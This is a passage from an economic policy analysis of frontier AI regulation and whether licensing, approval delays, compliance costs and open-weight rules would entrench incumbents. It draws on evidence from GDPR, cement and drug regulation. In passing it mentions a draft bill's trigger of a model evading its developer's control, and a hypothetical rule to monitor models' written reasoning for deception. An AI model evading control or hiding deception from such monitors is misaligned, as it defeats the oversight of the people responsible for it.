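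Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published their own plans that summer. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three executives wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and one American-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have, with Amodei favouring a federal agency that could block a release. This disagreement may matter less than it appears to, because certification would work much like a government permit if hospitals, banks and cloud companies refused to use or host uncertified models.

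Congress started with a lighter proposal. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to publish safety frameworks like those California requires. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also override state laws on the development of models for three years. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

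In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Amodei's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. But by October, Trahan and Obernolte were leading a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. This account of the bill comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises a Politico article of 16 October.

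The same article revealed a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found that one of the listed dangers was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the release.

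The government could halt a model only by showing a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and evaluation.

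An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented the proposals the company had been making since June. The draft is still noticeably less strict than aviation-style certification. An aircraft can't fly until its maker has shown that it is safe, but under the draft a developer could sell a model unless the government persuaded a judge that it was dangerous. This would shift much of the burden of proof, and of the delay, from the developer to the state. A small company would find that easier to manage, provided it could afford the evaluators.

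### Licences to train and limits on training

A licence to train puts the decision earlier, before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who helped lead the Senate hearing of May 2023, published a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* that September. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a licence from an independent oversight body. To keep it, they would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework was an outline and gave no compute or revenue threshold.

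This differs from the laws in force in the discretion it gives the agency. Officials can cite a test result when they refuse a release, but when they decide on a training run they must rely mainly on the applicant's plans, staff and past conduct, and a new company has little past conduct to show.

A cap requires no judgement about the applicant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and require monitoring of somewhat smaller runs. Countries would also gather large groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could watch. At the same chip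 price as before, a run at the limit costs about $1.4 million, so frontier developers could no longer train new models at anything near their present scale.

This is by far the most restrictive rule described here, but it is not obviously the best for incumbents. OpenAI would face the same ceiling as a ten-person startup and could not use its extra money to train a larger model. The effect on incumbents would depend heavily on how the rule treated existing models. If companies could keep selling models trained above the limit, no newcomer could lawfully match them. If companies had to withdraw those models, the leaders would lose most of their advantage.

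### How heavy the present rules are

If heavy regulation means requiring permission or setting binding limits, the three American state laws are mostly light. They require developers to publish, report, register and, in Illinois from 2028, undergo an audit. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A startup below the revenue line has to file only a short release report and the occasional incident report, so it is hard to see how these laws could already have closed the frontier to startups. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

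The EU's law is harder to dismiss as light regulation. Providers have a binding duty to reduce systemic risk, the threshold takes no account of revenue, and the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal. Of these laws, only the EU's places substantial duties on a small company training near the frontier. Even so, a developer can release a model before resolving any dispute with the regulator. Britain had no law on frontier development when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommended a flexible regulator guided by broad principles. The burden on developers would depend more on that regulator's decisions than on its statute.

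The claim about concentration and cartels is therefore mainly about proposed measures: approval before release, licences to train, and caps. Evidence is limited because nobody has yet observed an AI market under any of them.

Without a formal approval system, governments may still restrict models. Politico reported, in the article that Bot Mutiny summarises, that export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models in the summer of 2026. Officials had reached the decision in a rapid series of phone calls with the company's executives. A statute that listed the grounds for a shutdown and involved a judge would have been slower and more predictable, and a new developer without contacts in the administration might well prefer it.

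## How rules can keep new developers out

A rule keeps new developers out if it costs them more than it costs incumbents, relative to what each can earn, or if it costs so much that the market can no longer support as many firms. Otherwise, it can raise every developer's costs without excluding anyone. Paperwork gets most of the attention but is probably the smallest cost. Delay, uncertainty, compulsory insurance and duties that an open-weight developer can't carry out could all matter more.

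### The price of paperwork

The cost of complying with a publication or reporting law is mostly fixed, like the cost of developing a model, so it is higher per customer for a company with few customers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes these administrative costs from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Most published estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws cover only administrative costs.

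Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $148 an hour, a consultant's rate cited in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000, or less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The chatbots read a version of the bill that still required outside audits, which New York later dropped.

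Official estimates of paperwork burdens may not be much more reliable than chatbots' guesses, which are weak evidence. The US Commerce Department estimated that a proposed rule on quarterly reporting of advanced models would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart asked chatbots about the same rule, and ChatGPT estimated 280 hours and Claude 1,140. Business groups told the department that its figure was far too low. In 2018, Congress's auditors found that one official paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

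The Future Society's more detailed *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. The nonprofit's researchers interviewed people at AI companies and outside evaluators, and borrowed figures from the regulation of cars and medical devices. They assumed that each model would need five extra staff, paid San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation that the model failed once, and a quality management system. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>.

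| Rule | Who made the estimate, and how | Cost to one developer |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 bill | Rinehart, by asking chatbots | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | US Commerce Department, for up to 15 companies | 333 hours a year |
| EU AI Act, 2023 draft | The Future Society, from staff time and fees | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |

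Nobody appears to have published an estimate for California's SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee described as "very light-touch". Commentators have offered more judgements than figures on the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought that big companies could mostly meet the draft's heaviest requirements, which leaves open whether small ones could.

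All these sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier system, which *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Future Society calculated that compliance would add 0.07 percent to the investment in the largest model it considered and 1.34 percent for the smallest. Relative to investment, the smaller developer's burden is about 19 times as large, though still small.

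Those percentages count the full purchase price of the chips as part of the cost of a single model. A startup that rents its chips spends much less, so compliance takes a larger share of its budget. At the earlier rental estimates of $140 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $14 million for 10<sup>25</sup>, the same compliance work would add a little over 1 percent to the cost of the larger run and about 8 percent to the smaller. Staff and experiments also cost money, so the true shares are lower. But the EU's heavier duties begin at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, where the added cost would still be noticeable to a startup.

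*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher estimates, in which the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. These estimates can't both apply to frontier training. For a developer that spends $1 billion, €400,000 is less than 0.1 percent of spending, while 17 percent would be $170 million.

Paperwork can become a serious barrier when a law demands information that developers don't have. A California bill of 2025, A.B. 412, would have required developers to track and disclose every registered copyrighted work in their training data. In *California's A.B. 412*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2025) called this an impossible standard that could crush startups. An incumbent might at least afford licences for a smaller collection of known works.

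Routine paperwork, by contrast, is likely to get cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually take opposite sides on AI regulation, expect AI to run required evaluations, draft transparency reports and watch for incidents. This would help small companies most, because they have the fewest customers to spread the cost across.

### What a threshold can and can't do

A newcomer avoids these costs if the law exempts it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on a company's annual spending, which could, for example, exempt any company that spends less than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect a high threshold to protect startups and reduce the pressure towards concentration.

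Exempting developers with revenue below $500 million is a good answer to the complaint about paperwork. But Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute whether these thresholds free them from compliance burdens, though he gives no figures for their compliance costs.

An exemption can, however, give a company a reason to stop growing. Suppose a developer keeps half of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, and new duties begin at revenue of $500 million. If those duties cost $20 million a year, crossing the threshold leaves the company worse off until its revenue reaches $540 million. A successful AI company might grow that much in a few weeks. If the duties cost $2 billion a year, the company is worse off until its revenue reaches $4.5 billion. Many owners would then keep their company small or sell it to an incumbent.

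Compute thresholds similarly tempt developers to stay just below them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that nobody has settled whether a developer should count the computing used to generate artificial training data or to restart a failed training run. A developer can count in whatever way keeps its model under the threshold. Regulators then have to audit its training records, which imposes costs on companies the threshold was supposed to exempt.

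Regulation can also apply to companies that only modify a model. California counts fine-tuning toward its compute threshold, so a startup that adapts an open-weight model trained with close to 10<sup>26</sup> operations could cross the threshold with a modest amount of its own training. It would probably have to meet the lighter requirements that apply to frontier developers of any size.

Other versions covered more models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. According to DLA Piper (2025), New York's December 2025 text covered some much smaller models if they were trained with the help of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, and the computing cost more than $5 million. New York has since aligned its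 law with California's current law, which has no such provision.

Large developers can also use contracts to pass duties on to their customers. A developer that must report incidents may require customers to keep logs and report faults within a day, and a ten-person company that depends on the model has little choice but to agree. New York's law as first signed would have limited this by voiding contracts that shift liability for compliance to others, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. These contracts mostly burden companies that build products on frontier models, so they affect entry at the frontier only if some of those companies would otherwise have trained their own frontier models.

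### Delay and uncertainty

Requiring approval before release delays a newcomer's first sales, and the company may run out of money before it is approved. Suppose a startup has $1 billion in the bank, spends $100 million a month and has one finished model. A six-month wait would use up $600 million before the startup had sold anything. An incumbent in the same queue can keep selling its previous model.

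According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Baidu had income from its search engine during the wait. The case doesn't show how many smaller companies would go out of business during a similar delay.

Uncertainty about licensing can keep a new developer out before it applies, because investors may decline to fund it. Suppose the developer needs $2 billion and would be worth $3 billion with a licence and nothing without one. An investor who is sure of the licence expects to gain $1 billion. With a 60 percent chance of the licence, the company is worth $1.8 billion on average, less than it needs, so a sensible investor declines. The agency would have no refusal on record, because the company never applied.

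Governments can create this uncertainty without a licensing law, and clear rules could reduce it. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that, by June 2026, AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation were complaining that his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

Clear rules could also help an unknown company find customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which businesses bear costs when an AI system fails, so developers can charge them more for safer models. A credible certificate could then make up for a newcomer's lack of reputation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also treats building legitimacy and trust as part of the companies' role, along with bearing the costs of regulation.

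How much this helps depends on what the certificate costs and how long it takes to get. If it costs $2 million and lets a newcomer sell to a hundred hospitals, the newcomer should welcome it. But a certificate that takes six months may arrive after the newcomer has run out of money, and some hospitals will treat it as a minimum and still choose a company they know. The trust argument is strongest for quick, inexpensive certification of models sold to cautious customers. It is much weaker for a developer whose main customers are programmers, who can try a model themselves in an afternoon.

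### Liability and security

Liability law can favour small companies. A developer with $50 million in assets can't pay more than $50 million, however much harm its model does. Such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has less reason to be careful than a rival with billions to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) includes this among the distorted incentives that insurers might correct.

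Requiring every frontier developer to carry insurance would favor established companies over new ones. If the law required $1 billion of cover and the insurer charged 3 percent, the premium would be $30 million whether the developer had a thousand customers or a hundred million. Insurers might also charge a new company more because it had no safety record, or refuse to cover it.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, favours a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. In Trout's ideal version, one specialised insurer would cover a few major AI companies and be owned by them. Such an insurer would have good reason to study the dangers closely. But a new developer might need cover from an insurer owned by its rivals before it could compete with them, so the mandate would need a rule on how the insurer admits new members.

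The cost of meeting security requirements is also largely fixed. A developer that must protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service needs guarded buildings, vetted staff and isolated networks, and protecting one model costs nearly as much as protecting ten. O'Keefe and Frazier think AI could automate much of the cybersecurity work, but not the physical protection of a data centre. A startup can rent chips in a secure data centre, so the cost need not be prohibitive, but the startup would then depend even more on the large cloud companies, several of which sell competing models.

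### Standards and open weights

A standard can exclude a newcomer even if complying costs the incumbents almost nothing. Suppose regulators require every developer to monitor its model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Companies whose models reason in words already have the tools. A newcomer whose model reasons internally, in numbers that nobody can read, can't comply, even if its model is safer. The rule may still be right, since nobody could verify that the model was safer, but it would also keep out a different technical approach.

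Incumbents often help write such standards because they know the most about the technology. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites research which found that the EU's reliance on technical standards hands part of the regulator's work to bodies that vendors influence. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that when the code was finished, a senior Commission official praised it as "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. Neither source shows that anyone shaped a standard to keep a rival out.

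A standard can also impose costs without adding much safety. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor does just enough on auditability to satisfy its customers' formal requirements, and it tries to reduce harm only to the extent that it expects someone to detect a failure. If the market worked this way, a newcomer would pay for the same documents as everyone else and the public would gain little from them.

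Open-weight developers have a more basic problem, because they lose control of a model once someone has downloaded it. They can't monitor how people use the copies, block a dangerous user, patch the model or recall it. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access can do all of these things at modest cost. A law requiring these measures would leave most of OpenAI's business intact but could make open release illegal. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, traces the problem to proposals that assume one company develops a product and controls its distribution.

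Liability could discourage developers from releasing open models even without a ban. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, campaigned against the RAISE bill because the bill would have made large developers liable for harm that others caused with modified versions of their open models. The coalition expected those developers to stop releasing open models in response. Even a company large enough to absorb an occasional lawsuit cannot estimate its liability for every modification a stranger might make.

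The enacted American laws mostly avoid this problem. A developer can publish its report before it releases the weights, and it has to report only the incidents it discovers, so it doesn't have to monitor every copy. The EU's power to request a withdrawal is harder to reconcile with open release, because a developer could take down its own download page but copies would remain on thousands of other computers.

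Legislators can fix such mismatches if someone points them out. Slater describes how open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to change recent bills while keeping the bills' safety goals. This took technical and legal expertise that many small projects don't have. Larger companies sometimes supply it. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, and Nvidia gains when more developers buy chips.

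### When a firm gains from higher costs

An incumbent may profit from a rule even though it must pay to comply. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens in a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. Each rival is too small to affect the price, so it sells until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. The dominant firm sells to the remaining customers.

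When a rule raises the rivals' marginal costs, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. For small changes, the condition is

Δ*MC* / Δ*AC* > 1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*)*f*)

where Δ*MC* is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost, Δ*AC* is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and *s* is the dominant firm's market share. The term *e* is the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and *f* is the percentage by which the rivals' sales rise.

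Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2.5. The right-hand side is then 2, so the firm gains only if its rivals' costs rise by more than twice as much as its own. If a monitoring rule costs the companies that host open-weight models $2 per customer, the price rises by $1. A dominant developer that pays $0.50 per customer to comply gains $0.50 per customer, while one that pays $1.20 loses $0.20. The advantage shrinks when customers are quicker to stop buying as the price rises, because *e* is then larger.

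Salop and Scheffman give a mandatory product standard as an example of a tactic that could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Their condition shows when a firm would benefit from a rule, but not whether the firm asked for the rule for that reason.

The condition concerns costs that rise with each sale, but paperwork, testing and insurance costs are mostly fixed. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from higher fixed costs even when its own rise as much as its competitors' or more, because the increase may drive a competitor out. The remaining firms then share its customers and compete less intensely.

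### A worked example

The earlier examples assumed the industry's total margin stays the same however many firms share it. In a Cournot market, economists' standard model of a few competing firms, each firm chooses how much to sell and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. Adding firms therefore lowers the price as well as each firm's share. If each of *n* equal firms earns $100 billion/(*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> a year before fixed costs, three firms would earn $6.25 billion each, four would earn $4 billion each, and five about $2.8 billion each.

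If training and other fixed costs come to $3.9 billion a year, the market can support only four firms. Paperwork costing $20 million would lower their profits but not change the number of firms. A long approval process that costs each firm $2 billion a year would reduce the number to three.

| | No rule | Paperwork | Long approval delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per firm | $3.9 billion | $3.92 billion | $5.9 billion |
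| Firms the market supports | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Profit per firm after fixed costs | $100 million | $80 million | $350 million |
| HHI | 2,500 | 2,500 | 3,333 |
| Output, as a share of the competitive level | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The competitive level is the amount customers would buy if the price just covered the cost of serving them. With three firms instead of four, the gap between price and that cost widens by a quarter, even without collusion, which would do further harm. Each remaining firm earns more than three times its former profit, although its fixed costs have risen by half. In this market, any rule that costs between $100 million and $2.25 billion per firm drives out the fourth firm and leaves the other three better off.

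Whether paperwork drives out the fourth firm depends on how close that firm already is to failing. If fixed costs were $3.99 billion, it would make only $10 million a year, and $20 million of paperwork would drive it out. If they were $3 billion, it could absorb nearly $1 billion of paperwork. A small compliance cost is therefore very unlikely to drive a firm out of a given market, but it could.

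The cost of delay rises with a firm's sales, so it isn't really a fixed cost. At a fixed cost of $3.9 billion, the market would still support three firms if the delay took a quarter of each firm's earnings before fixed costs, but only two if it took half. The $2 billion figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured what a long approval process would cost a frontier developer.

The example also assumes that the rule applies to everyone. If the law exempts the fourth firm, that firm stays in the market, at least until it grows. A foreign firm might also avoid the rule. Eden (2026) observes in *New York's RAISE Act* that the state has no practical way to enforce its law against a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. The market could then keep four firms, but only those within the regulator's reach would bear the burden.

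Real developers also differ in size. If four firms had 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of sales and the smallest left, with its customers dividing in proportion among the rest, the HHI would rise by about 370 points, rather than the 833 points for four equal firms. Assuming that developers compete by choosing how much to sell is reasonable for now, because the shortage of chips limits how many customers each can serve. With plentiful chips and nearly identical models, they would compete on price until little margin was left, and the market might not support even three developers. If their models suited different customers, it could support more than four.

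Official approval might persuade cautious customers to buy, which would raise demand above the $100 billion in the formula. Demand would have to reach $147.5 billion for four firms to cover a fixed cost of $5.9 billion, so the gain in trust would have to be very large to offset a long delay. No increase in demand would be needed to offset $20 million of paperwork.

Finally, the example assumes that a firm leaves as soon as it can't cover its costs. Frontier developers have often kept operating at a loss for years because investors expected large profits later. A fourth developer with patient investors might stay through the delay, while a fifth that had not yet raised money would never start.

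## What regulation did to competition in other industries

Economists have studied how licences, approval rules and compliance costs affected entry in industries that have had them for decades. Their work is relevant to the first three premises of the claim about AI, but it provides little evidence on premise 4, because none of the studies below tested for collusion. The most convincing studies compare the regulated market with a similar one that the rule didn't cover, such as the market in another country or the market for a similar product.

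### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies collect and share personal data. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the two days before enforcement began, they opened more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which suppliers' servers each page contacted. They repeated the scan 13 times by early December.

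Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep large suppliers than small ones, so the HHI for all suppliers rose from 146 to 171. The HHI for advertising suppliers rose by a quarter, from 348 to 436. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

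The researchers suggest that websites saw large suppliers as offering a better product or a lower legal risk. This differs from the fixed cost of paperwork, because a small supplier could comply fully and still lose its customers. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a privacy pop-up, which suggests that the websites' choices, rather than their visitors', caused the change.

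By December the overall index had returned to its starting level. Of the four largest categories of supplier, only advertising was still more concentrated, by about 6 percent, though several much smaller categories were too. The recovery is hard to interpret because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could take the risk. Johnson and colleagues also had only one scan from before the deadline and no comparison group of sites unaffected by the law. Still, sites dropped 11 percent of their suppliers within days of the deadline, and it is difficult to think of a cause other than the law. Johnson and colleagues also cite work by Zhuo and colleagues that found no effect of the GDPR on connections between internet networks, though website suppliers account for only a modest part of the traffic between those networks.

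Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a much larger effect on mobile apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the entry of new ones fell by 47 percent. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built.

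The figure for disappearing apps is doubtful. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Google's store lost about 117,000 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, not much more than it had lost before the law.

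The evidence that the GDPR reduced entry is stronger. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But entry had started to fall on both stores before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as the researchers argue, or the app market may have been past its peak. Because the GDPR covers foreign developers with European users, the researchers again had no unaffected group for comparison.

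The missing apps included many that would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. If developers could predict success, a costly rule would deter only the apps that few people wanted. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

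### Cement and the cost of entry

The American cement industry resembles the earlier worked example of a market with room for four firms. Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers mostly sell nearby, and the median regional market has four producers. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied what happened after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Anyone building a new plant had to get an extra environmental certification, which industry sources estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million. Existing plants needed new operating permits but not this certification. The government took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so in the meantime the law raised the cost of entry without changing the cost of making cement.

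Ryan counted 15 entries in the 1980s and only 4 in the years after the law. He couldn't observe entry costs, so he inferred them from firms' behaviour. If a market looked profitable and nobody entered, he concluded that entry must have been expensive. He estimated that the average sunk cost of entry (money a firm can't recover if it leaves) rose by 22 percent, from $183 million to $223 million.

Ryan then simulated a typical market that began with two incumbents and two possible entrants. With the higher entry costs, the market had four firms 40 percent less often, and the average price rose from about $67 to $68 a ton. The larger incumbent's profits rose by $33 million in present value, more than its new permits cost. Counting only compliance costs would have suggested that the law hurt this firm. Ryan estimated that buyers and producers nationwide together lost at least $810 million. He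 left out the value of cleaner air, which could exceed that loss.

The incumbent's estimated gain of $33 million has a standard error of $19 million, so the true gain could be close to zero. The estimated rise in entry costs is four to eight times the price of the certification. Delay and legal uncertainty might explain the difference, but so might something unrelated to the law, because Ryan compared the industry only with its own past.

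Simple counts of firms are misleading here. Ryan found 51 exits before 1990 and 6 afterwards. Net of entries, the industry lost 36 producers before the law and 2 after it, so anyone counting firms might have thought the law had helped competition.

### Approval before sale

Drug regulation is closer to what Dario Amodei and others propose for AI. Before 1962, American drugmakers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe. That year, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to prove that it worked. The number of new chemical compounds introduced as drugs fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

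Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed compliance costs for a marked reduction in innovation. He estimated that patients lost much more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net harm was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

Economists disputed this almost at once, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it. Comparing the years before and after 1962 doesn't rule out other explanations. Researchers might have been running out of promising compounds after a very productive decade, or drug companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide even if Congress had done nothing. The net figure also depends on how quickly doctors would have recognised an ineffective drug without the FDA.

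*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) used research productivity in Britain as a control, to help separate the effects of FDA rules from those of a worldwide shortage of good ideas. It found that FDA rules caused what Thomas called devastating reductions in research productivity at small American drug companies, while the largest apparently benefited through higher sales. Britain is an imperfect comparison because it also began reviewing new drugs after thalidomide. But a worldwide shortage of good ideas should have affected both countries, so it can't easily explain the difference Thomas found. This result is the best historical support for premise 2, that a rule falls harder on newcomers.

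Medical devices provide a cleaner test, because the FDA has loosened its rules for some established types of device and not for others. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared the two groups. Deregulation led to more and better new technologies, and the increase was largest among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. More firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. However, the FDA didn't choose which types to deregulate at random, and presumably picked ones it already understood well, so the results may not apply to a technology whose dangers are still unclear.

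Entry by imitators can also reduce invention. In 2017 the United States made it easier for manufacturers to sell generic drugs, which are copies of existing ones. *Peltzman Revisited* reports significantly more entry and lower prices afterwards. The paper also estimates that easier copying discourages innovation, but that consumers gained more from competition than they lost from reduced innovation. Its estimate relies on a model of the industry, since nobody can count the drugs that companies decided not to develop.

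Approval can also burden the first applicant more than later ones. According to the Smith School of Business, the economist Ariel Stern found that delays in approving new kinds of medical device made small firms less likely to be first to market. A small company may do better to let a larger rival seek approval first, and then enter with a similar device. Stern suggested that regulators could remove some of the uncertainty by publishing guidance earlier.

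Some evidence points the other way. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses differences between American and European rules for medical devices to estimate what testing is worth to buyers. In the paper's model, the market shuts down if regulatory testing is uninformative, because buyers consider the devices too risky. American policy came close to the best balance between safety and access. Europe tested less before sale, and the paper estimates that more testing there could raise the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 20 percent. The size of that gain depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly doctors learn from experience. Newcomers can't gain from a market that has shut down, so premise 1 can fail when buyers have no other way to judge a product.

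### Studies of many industries at once

Medium-sized firms can face higher compliance costs, relative to their wages, than either small or large firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses detailed records of occupations and their tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was between 1.34 and 3.33 percent from 2002 to 2014. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that medium-sized firms bore costs 47 percent higher than small firms and 18 percent higher than large ones. If the smallest firms spent 1 percent of their wages on compliance, those with about 500 employees would spend 1.47 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent.

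The share may rise at first because rules exempt small firms or officials seldom inspect them, and then fall between medium and large firms because of fixed costs. The data omit companies that regulation deterred from starting, as well as work that firms send to outside lawyers and accountants. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers cite surveys in which outside advisers accounted for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. Small firms without a legal department probably spend a larger share on outside advisers.

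Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, compared 40 years of entry across American industries with Tobin's Q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the cost of replacing their assets. A high Q should attract entrants, because building a new company costs less than investors would pay for it. It did so until the late 1990s, but then the relationship disappeared. They concluded that lobbying and regulation could explain the change, but returns to scale could not. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they acknowledged that their industry-level estimates of returns to scale had limited statistical power, and added firm-level estimates, which also showed no broad increase.

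Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, concluded that rising federal regulation could not explain the long decline in new business activity. They measured each industry's regulation using a database of restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", in the federal code. They compared this with the rates at which new establishments opened and jobs appeared and disappeared, and found no significant relationship in a variety of statistical models for 1999 to 2011. Counting words is a crude measure, because a sentence that bans selling a product without a licence may count for less than a page of labelling instructions.

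Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, tried to measure the cost of rules in dollars instead, using machine learning to extract compliance costs from the documents for all significant federal regulations from 1970 to 2018. Singla found that these costs rose by $1 trillion. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, Singla's main result is that they account for more than 30 percent of the rise in American market power since the 1990s. Dollars are a better measure than words if the documents are accurate, but official estimates of compliance costs have often been badly wrong. Agencies may also write more rules for industries in which large firms are already gaining power, in which case market power would be partly a cause of the regulation.

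Because of these disagreements, the average effect of regulation on entry is uncertain. Even if researchers agreed on an average, it would be weak evidence about frontier AI, because it would cover rules as different as food labelling and nuclear licensing, and would include industries that a newcomer can enter with a few thousand dollars.

### Which findings carry over to AI

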